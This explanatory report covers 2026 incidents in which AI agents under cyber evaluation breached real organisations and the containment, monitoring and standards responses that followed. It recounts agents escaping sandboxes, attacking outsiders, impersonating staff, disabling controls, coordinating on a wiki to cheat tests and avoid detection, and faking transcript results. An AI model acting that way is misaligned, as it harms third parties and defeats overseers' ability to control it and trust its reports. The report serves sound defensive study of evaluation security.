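OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they were told to break into fictional targets, in an environment run by an outside firm. A configuration error had given them internet access, and they mistook real targets for part of the simulation.

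Anthropic began its review and halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest case dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reported that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the breaches either. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although another firm had built the test environment.

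Breaches of this kind were very rare. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, counts six affected runs among the 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. Even at that rate, a company that runs tests on this scale should expect several breaches.

The outside firm was Irregular, which had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. In August, Meta disclosed an incident linked to Irregular and said its model had neither escaped from a sandbox nor carried out a sophisticated attack. Google disclosed another in September. Gemini had got into protected systems at three companies during a standard cyber evaluation in May, and Google said the model took them to be part of the test. Google had learned of this from Irregular only in late July. Heather Adkins,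 Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model stopped in all three cases, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Irregular told reporters that the Google case was "the same issue" it had already reported (TechRadar, *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*). If so, these disclosures point to one mistake that affected several customers, rather than several companies independently losing control of their models. They also show a risk in relying on a few specialist testers. When developers share a test environment, a single wrong setting can expose outsiders to all of their models, and the developers may learn about it only when the testing firm does.

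### A test with the internet left open

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. Since 25 July it had been running seven models on two cyber challenges, with their safety filters off and intentionally open internet access. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and AISI then declared a security incident. It says it contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

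In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model tried to manipulate a real programmer. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), states that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI still treated this as "a serious security incident".

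AISI's rate of one run in 12 isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because Anthropic counts only runs in which a model got into a real organisation, while AISI includes failed attempts. AISI's agents also had an open connection from the start, whereas most of the agents in Anthropic's records may never have tried to use one. Neither rate would be a good guide to the risk of a new test with a different model and set-up.

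### A public wiki and Epoch AI's website

In late August, two outside researchers looking for other signs of rogue agents found that some had turned DseWiki, a German website for web developers, into a message board. According to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*, the agents had made more than 15,000 edits since May, many of them about how to cheat on internal tests and avoid detection. A moderator had started deleting the pages in June. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) says that the agents, believed to be OpenAI's, were trading answers on a timed test, and that volunteers then found other sites used the same way. The case is worrying because outsiders found it before any AI company disclosed it, although spam on a neglected wiki does much less harm than a break-in.

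In October Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested agents under conditions close to those behind the Hugging Face attack to see whether they would break rules when given an impossible task. The company said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its normal safeguards on, though Epoch AI, whose website they attacked, has not independently verified the model. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, Trajectory Labs asked the agents for the official answers to ten problems from Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark that did not exist, and told them repeatedly never to stop or give up.

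On 20 October, about 40 agents started looking for administrator passwords and private test records on Epoch's live site. Epoch noticed the traffic and set up a decoy and a hotline for agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Trajectory Labs learned what had happened from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

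The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real site. Trajectory Labs tightened its controls several times, and agents got around them each time. From 26 October Epoch took part knowing that agents would have internet access, so the later traffic was not an unexpected intrusion. Trajectory Labs then cut the agents off from the internet completely and gave them a fake control that appeared to block their connection. The agents disabled it in all three completed runs.

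GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November. Trajectory Labs said it had never told the agents to hack anyone or impersonate people, but admitted that it had not asked Epoch's permission and had used too few protections. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs recommended strictly isolating such experiments, even when they have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

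### Faulty environments or persistent agents?

Some of these incidents happened mainly because testers made mistakes, and others mainly because agents kept looking for a way around obstacles. Testers can correct a wrong setting, but if agents keep trying to get past a barrier, strengthening it may work only until the next model. Cotra called securing the environment alone a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

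Irregular's tests are the best evidence that faulty environments led to harm. The agents had instructions to break into something, and a mistake put real companies within their reach. A human security tester with the wrong list of targets could have done the same damage. This was also the more common problem by number of victims, accounting for all six organisations that Anthropic and Google disclosed.

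The model still made some difference. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three Anthropic models behaved differently from one another once they had evidence that their targets were real. Each model was doing a different exercise, which could explain part of the difference.

AISI's results are a better comparison because several models ran on the same challenges. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to AISI's statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. This uneven split suggests that open internet access wasn't the whole cause. Greater hacking ability doesn't explain the gap either, since Sol did slightly better than Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber range. However, the numbers are small, and a single run can produce several actions.

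Trajectory Labs' experiment is the clearest evidence of persistence, because the agents got past one correction after another. But the company had told the agents never to give up, so the experiment is a poor guide to how agents behave under ordinary instructions. It does show that an impossible task and an instruction to persist can be enough to make agents attack outsiders, even with a model's normal safeguards on.

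Both explanations apply to the Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI accepts. The test environment had unknown flaws and a service that all the agents shared, but the agents needed days of coordinated work to exploit them. OpenAI's review of the research model's training also suggests that faulty training environments helped make the agents persistent. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no setting for it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. A broken training task can therefore teach an agent to treat barriers as problems to solve, and the agent has a reason to do the same when an evaluation task is broken.

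OpenAI stresses that the agents ran without the controls its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments, its production instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that how testers set up an agent matters as much as how the developer trained it. The controls are still not a guarantee, because a hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would leave seven, and a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

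IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) offers a third explanation, poor monitoring. This explains why some attacks went so far, but not why agents attacked anyone. AISI found its problem within three days and Trajectory Labs overnight, while OpenAI had a relevant alert two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. But by the time AISI and Trajectory Labs ran their tests, everyone in the field knew what to look for.

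The agents' persistence better explains the most damaging attack, but configuration errors explain more of the breaches. Better settings would probably have prevented every incident that Anthropic and Google disclosed. They would have helped OpenAI much less, because its agents found previously unknown flaws.

### What the incidents did to the tests

The attack on Hugging Face also spoiled the evaluation OpenAI was running. The scorer accepted any correct flag, however the agent had obtained it, so an agent could pass an impossible task by submitting a flag it had worked out from public code. Other agents held back flags that would have passed, or wrecked their own runs to gather information for the group. Scores from these runs could be too high for some agents and too low for others, and a simple correction can't fix both.

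The agents had also stopped working independently, because those with the same task formed teams and shared their work. Six runs that share notes are closer to one long run with six times the budget. METR found that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A success in such a run shows what a large group of agents can do. That is important for judging the danger, but it is not what ExploitGym was supposed to measure.

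Reviewers rely on transcripts to detect these problems, and the agents tried to falsify the transcripts too. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its sample, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. All the examples it saw were small tests, but it warned it could have missed more sophisticated ones. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. The two reports may refer to different logs, but outsiders can't tell which records to trust.

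Some of the damage may outlast the incident. Agents copied private test data from Hugging Face to public pages, and a later model could learn answers from any readable copy. The 198 unsolved tasks also remain a problem for anyone who uses ExploitGym. If all of them are impossible, a perfect hacker could score only 78% (700 out of 898) by the intended route, and any higher score would suggest cheating.

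The attack showed more about what the models could do than the test did. The agents found unknown flaws and broke into a company that was defending itself, which ExploitGym's exercises can only approximate. But nobody had controlled the conditions, so OpenAI could not say how much of the result came from the model, the number of agents or the unusually large token budgets.

The incidents also left developers with fewer test results. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July, less than three weeks before it had to decide whether it could rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July.

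## What does it take to protect an evaluation?

Before testers could restart their cyber evaluations, they had to work out how to contain capable agents while keeping the tests realistic enough to be useful. Someone could also steal an unrestricted model, and a test loses much of its value once its answers reach a model's training data.

### What needs protecting

| What needs protecting | From what | Typical protection |
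|---|---|---|
| People and systems outside the test | The agent | A sealed network and live monitoring |
| Answers, scorer and logs | The agent | Separate machines that the agent can't reach |
| Private tasks, and models with their safeguards off | Thieves and insiders | Access for few people and a limited time |
| Test material | Leaks into training data | Limits on publishing tasks and on reusing transcripts |

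The main protection for outsiders is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's commands run. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes software for building one. The model itself usually runs on its developer's servers, so even a well-sealed sandbox needs one outside connection.

An agent that can read the answers or change the logs can spoil a result without leaving the sandbox. Testers can make this harder by running the scorer on another machine and recording the agent's actions somewhere it can't write. They also need trustworthy logs for the rest of the evaluation, including finding out whether the agent attacked anyone.

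Model theft is a greater worry in dangerous-capability tests than in ordinary ones because testers often use "helpful-only" models, which lack the public versions' guardrails. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious insider could use an unrestricted model for large-scale cyberattacks. Outside testing means more people and passwords to protect. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven security risks of such testing, including model theft, stolen login details and access that lasts too long.

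Keeping test material out of training data conflicts with openness. If testers publish full transcripts, other people can check the results, but future models can also learn the tasks from them. Even an unpublished task passes through the developer's servers when the developer's model attempts it, so testers depend on the developer not to train on it. Agents can also leak material. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke through to the internet and posted its benchmark results publicly, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private.

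### What AISI changed

AISI gave agents internet access in its July test so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and had resumed most of the work by 1 October.

AISI first changed its rules on internet access, which used to be standard in its cyber testing. Staff now have to justify connecting a test to the internet. AISI is also adding controls to its cyber ranges to allow some connections and block others. Its other evaluations already had such controls.

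The second change is live monitoring, which covers each evaluation and can block actions outside the agent's task. In July, AISI relied on its general security system, which took three days to detect a problem.

AISI also redesigned its tests. In some of the July runs, a badly configured prompt had led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI now checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so better tasks won't be enough on their own. AISI's guiding principle is that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

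AISI said in its October update that some of the security work was unfinished. In August it was also searching old evaluations for behaviour it might have missed and planning an independent review with METR. Complicated environments are still hard to set up correctly. The router error in Zero Energy affected only the simulated company, but a similar mistake at the edge of the range could have exposed outsiders.

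### Several barriers instead of one

Anthropic concluded that it had relied mostly on a single barrier, the configuration of the test environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes several more. A classifier now monitors for agents that aggressively probe the environment, try to escape or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and is using unreleased models to look for weaknesses in its systems.

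Anthropic searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found several incorrect sandbox settings that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

Suppose a test network is wrongly open in one set-up out of 100, and a monitor misses one in ten attempts to attack outsiders. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets past both barriers, but they may not be independent. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff named a fictional target without realising that the name matched a real domain. A monitor with a list of permitted targets would have found that name on the list and might have approved an attack on the real company, but one that flags any unexpected internet connection would still have caught it. Barriers therefore add more protection when they don't all rely on the same information.

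Live monitoring can also distort a score. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000 and ends the run, it will interrupt about 1% of runs with 100 actions, 10% of runs with 1,000, and 63% of runs with 10,000. Counting these interruptions as failures would lower agents' scores most on the longest tasks, which matter most near a danger threshold. Testers should review the flagged runs and repeat those that the monitor stopped by mistake.

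OpenAI relies more on people to stop a run. It requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Even if OpenAI meets its alert target, a run could continue for up to an hour after detection. That is far less than the nine days OpenAI needed in July, but a fast agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. Anthropic's automatic block is quicker, though probably more likely to interrupt legitimate runs.

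OpenAI also kept many evaluations and training runs paused until it had moved them to upgraded environments. It prioritized safety and alignment work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This makes sense because a long pause in safety testing would leave the company knowing less about the models it was trying to contain.

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that a safety case covering containment should come before each frontier training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, long used in other safety-critical industries, as arguments for deploying a system. OpenAI's version would come before the model exists, so it would have to rely partly on smaller models. OpenAI had already done something similar in August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training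 After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its plan to "validate our safeguards" in smaller runs before starting its largest one.

Successfully containing smaller models is weak evidence that containment will hold for the next model if that model is much better at finding flaws. A containment case is more convincing if it shows that the network has no route to the outside than if it argues that the model won't find one. The claim that no route exists can also be wrong, as OpenAI learned when its agents exploited an unknown flaw, but experts can check it before training begins.

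Good results in earlier behavioural tests are not enough either. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test that uses a deliberately misconfigured hacking challenge with no permitted solution to see what the model does when it gets stuck.

### A hacking test that needs the internet

Suppose testers want to know whether an agent can break into a fictional company's web server. A human attacker would use the internet to download tools, read about newly discovered flaws and perhaps write to the company's employees. If testers cut off the agent's internet access without replacing any of this, the agent may fail because it lacks a tool that a real attacker could quickly download.

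Testers can provide substitutes for most of what the agent needs. They can put copies of common tools, manuals and the public records of software flaws inside the sandbox. The copy of the records should date from before anyone published a solution to the task. Another model can play the employees and answer the agent's messages.

There are also options between a sealed network and an open one:

| Set-up | What the agent can reach | What the score may miss | Danger to outsiders |
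|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed network | The target and the supplied tools | Skills that depend on other tools or information | Low |
| Simulated internet | Copies of websites, and simulated people | How real sites and people would respond | Low |
| Approved destinations | A short list of real sites | Anything not on the list | Moderate |
| Open internet | Almost everything | Very little | High |

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari to test agents in stages. Tests would start with simulated networks and artificial targets, then add approved destinations with decoy data. Testers would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval. Even a short list needs care, because agents can exchange messages through any site that accepts posts.

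In the web-server example, testers can find out how much the sealed network lowers the agent's success rate. They record every tool or page that the agent requests and can't get, add the reasonable ones to the sandbox, and run the test again. If the success rate rises from 20% to 50%, the first score was low mostly because tools were missing. If it hardly changes, the network restrictions probably weren't the problem. This takes extra runs, but it helps testers judge whether an open connection is worth the risk.

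Simulated services also make tests easier to repeat. Google built a synthetic version of the web, with thousands of websites, to test Chrome's web-browsing agent. According to Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, the live web changes too often for reliable tests, but every run in the simulation can start from the same state.

A model may notice that it is in a simulation. Google found that an agent suspected a test when told to visit an obviously fake address. Its engineers therefore let the agent enter a real site's usual address and sent the request to a local copy. This works well for everyday browsing, but a hacking agent inspects its surroundings much more closely. In April, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial efforts to hide this information.

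Whether an agent recognises a simulation matters less for a capability test than for a propensity test. An agent that recognises a simulated company can still show that it knows how to break in, provided it keeps trying. But its restraint or aggression towards an obvious fake is weak evidence of whether it would attack a real company.

Anthropic has studied measuring realism by how easily transcripts of its automated audits can be told apart from real use. Cyber testers could similarly have a model sort records from a cyber range and from an authorised test of a real network. If the model did little better than chance, the range would be fairly convincing, at least to that model.

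Greater realism also creates a risk, because models that often encounter convincing fake companies have more reason to assume that a real one is fake. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if its environment was real, and then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The set-up had encouraged this mistake, because the model had been told that it had no internet access when it did.

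Anthropic now recommends stating limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if testers leave the connection open by mistake. But the model may disobey, so testers still need to seal the network.

### Who should be responsible?

Developers know their models best and decide who may test them without safeguards. Every request to the model also passes through their servers, even when another firm runs the test, so a developer could monitor the agent live without controlling the tester's network.

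Anthropic hadn't been doing this consistently. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote to the company, criticising it for starting its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. His office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. That may be too harsh, because a later review could have found them, but three months is a long time for an outside company not to know about a break-in.

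Testing firms have to be responsible for the environments they build, because customers usually can't inspect those environments. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one problem in one evaluation scenario. OpenAI was among the affected customers and learned of the problem from Irregular on 29 July. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion column, argues that contracts should cover this shared infrastructure as well as the individual test. Testers would record the configuration of each run, so that if they discovered a fault months later, they could tell every customer whose runs it had affected. This requirement seems sensible and would probably take little work to meet. Irregular has described work on better records, sharing evidence and rechecking its environments.

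Government institutes can test several companies' models and may have access to security expertise that a small firm lacks. But AISI's incident shows that they also make serious mistakes, so someone should check their environments too.

It would be simpler if everyone followed one standard, but none seems to have been widely adopted by December 2026.

 

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that include sealing the network by default, checking it before every evaluation, confirming that tasks are solvable and monitoring runs live. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. These practices are a good basis for a common standard, but if each developer writes its own rules, a firm that tests for four companies will have to follow four sets of them.

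TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, looked for a standard that grades how well a sandbox contains an agent. It found that well-known guides from NIST, RAND and others cover related problems, such as managing risk or preventing the theft of models. The closest match was a community proposal from March 2026, still under review, which separately scores seven layers of protection, including network access and credentials such as passwords. The author has a commercial interest in the subject, but separate scores would be useful because strong protection in one layer can't make up for a hole in another.

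Governments have not filled this gap. When the US government arranged new voluntary evaluations by CAISI, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which testing standards the agency would use. AISI published its views on technical best practice on 12 October and said it would work with industry and others to develop them.

Until there is a common standard, it makes most sense for whoever runs the environment to verify that it is sealed, and for the developer to monitor the model independently. A mistake by one would then be less likely to disable both protections.

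### What small evaluators can afford

Monitoring runs as heavily as OpenAI does adds about a fifth to their cost, so a small evaluator that spent $600,000 on runs of long tasks would pay about $120,000 more. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model spend a long time trying to escape, under close human supervision, before a large evaluation begins.

Staffing may be harder than paying for computing power. Runs on a range like Zero Energy can last well over a day, so someone has to be available at night to respond to alerts. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes more than four full-time people for a single post. A small non-profit could let the monitor stop runs automatically and have staff review them in the morning, but it would lose more runs to false alarms.

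The environments are also expensive and may not stay useful for long. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that Zero Energy, which took five months of work, "was solved the first time we used it". Small evaluators could lower the cost by sharing a secure facility and bringing only their own tasks, but one fault there could again affect all of them.

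Security requirements could also reduce the number of independent tests. Hurel and colleagues find that developers have restricted what outside researchers can test because of worries about security. Although Google supported their report, they note that evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers learn less than those who can inspect a model's internal workings, and they propose matching security controls to each kind of access.

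Anthropic's rules give the company some influence over how outsiders test its models. If a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its task. This rule is reasonable after the summer's breaches, but a developer could use a similar one to block a test that might embarrass it. Publishing the requirements in advance and letting a third party judge whether an evaluator meets them would make that harder.

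Governments can also restrict access. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. AISI's access still depends on voluntary agreements.

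Evaluators have a stronger claim to access in the European Union. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to model versions without safeguards where appropriate. However, Hurel and colleagues note that the code doesn't define what access is appropriate, so a developer and an evaluator can still disagree about how much access can be given securely.
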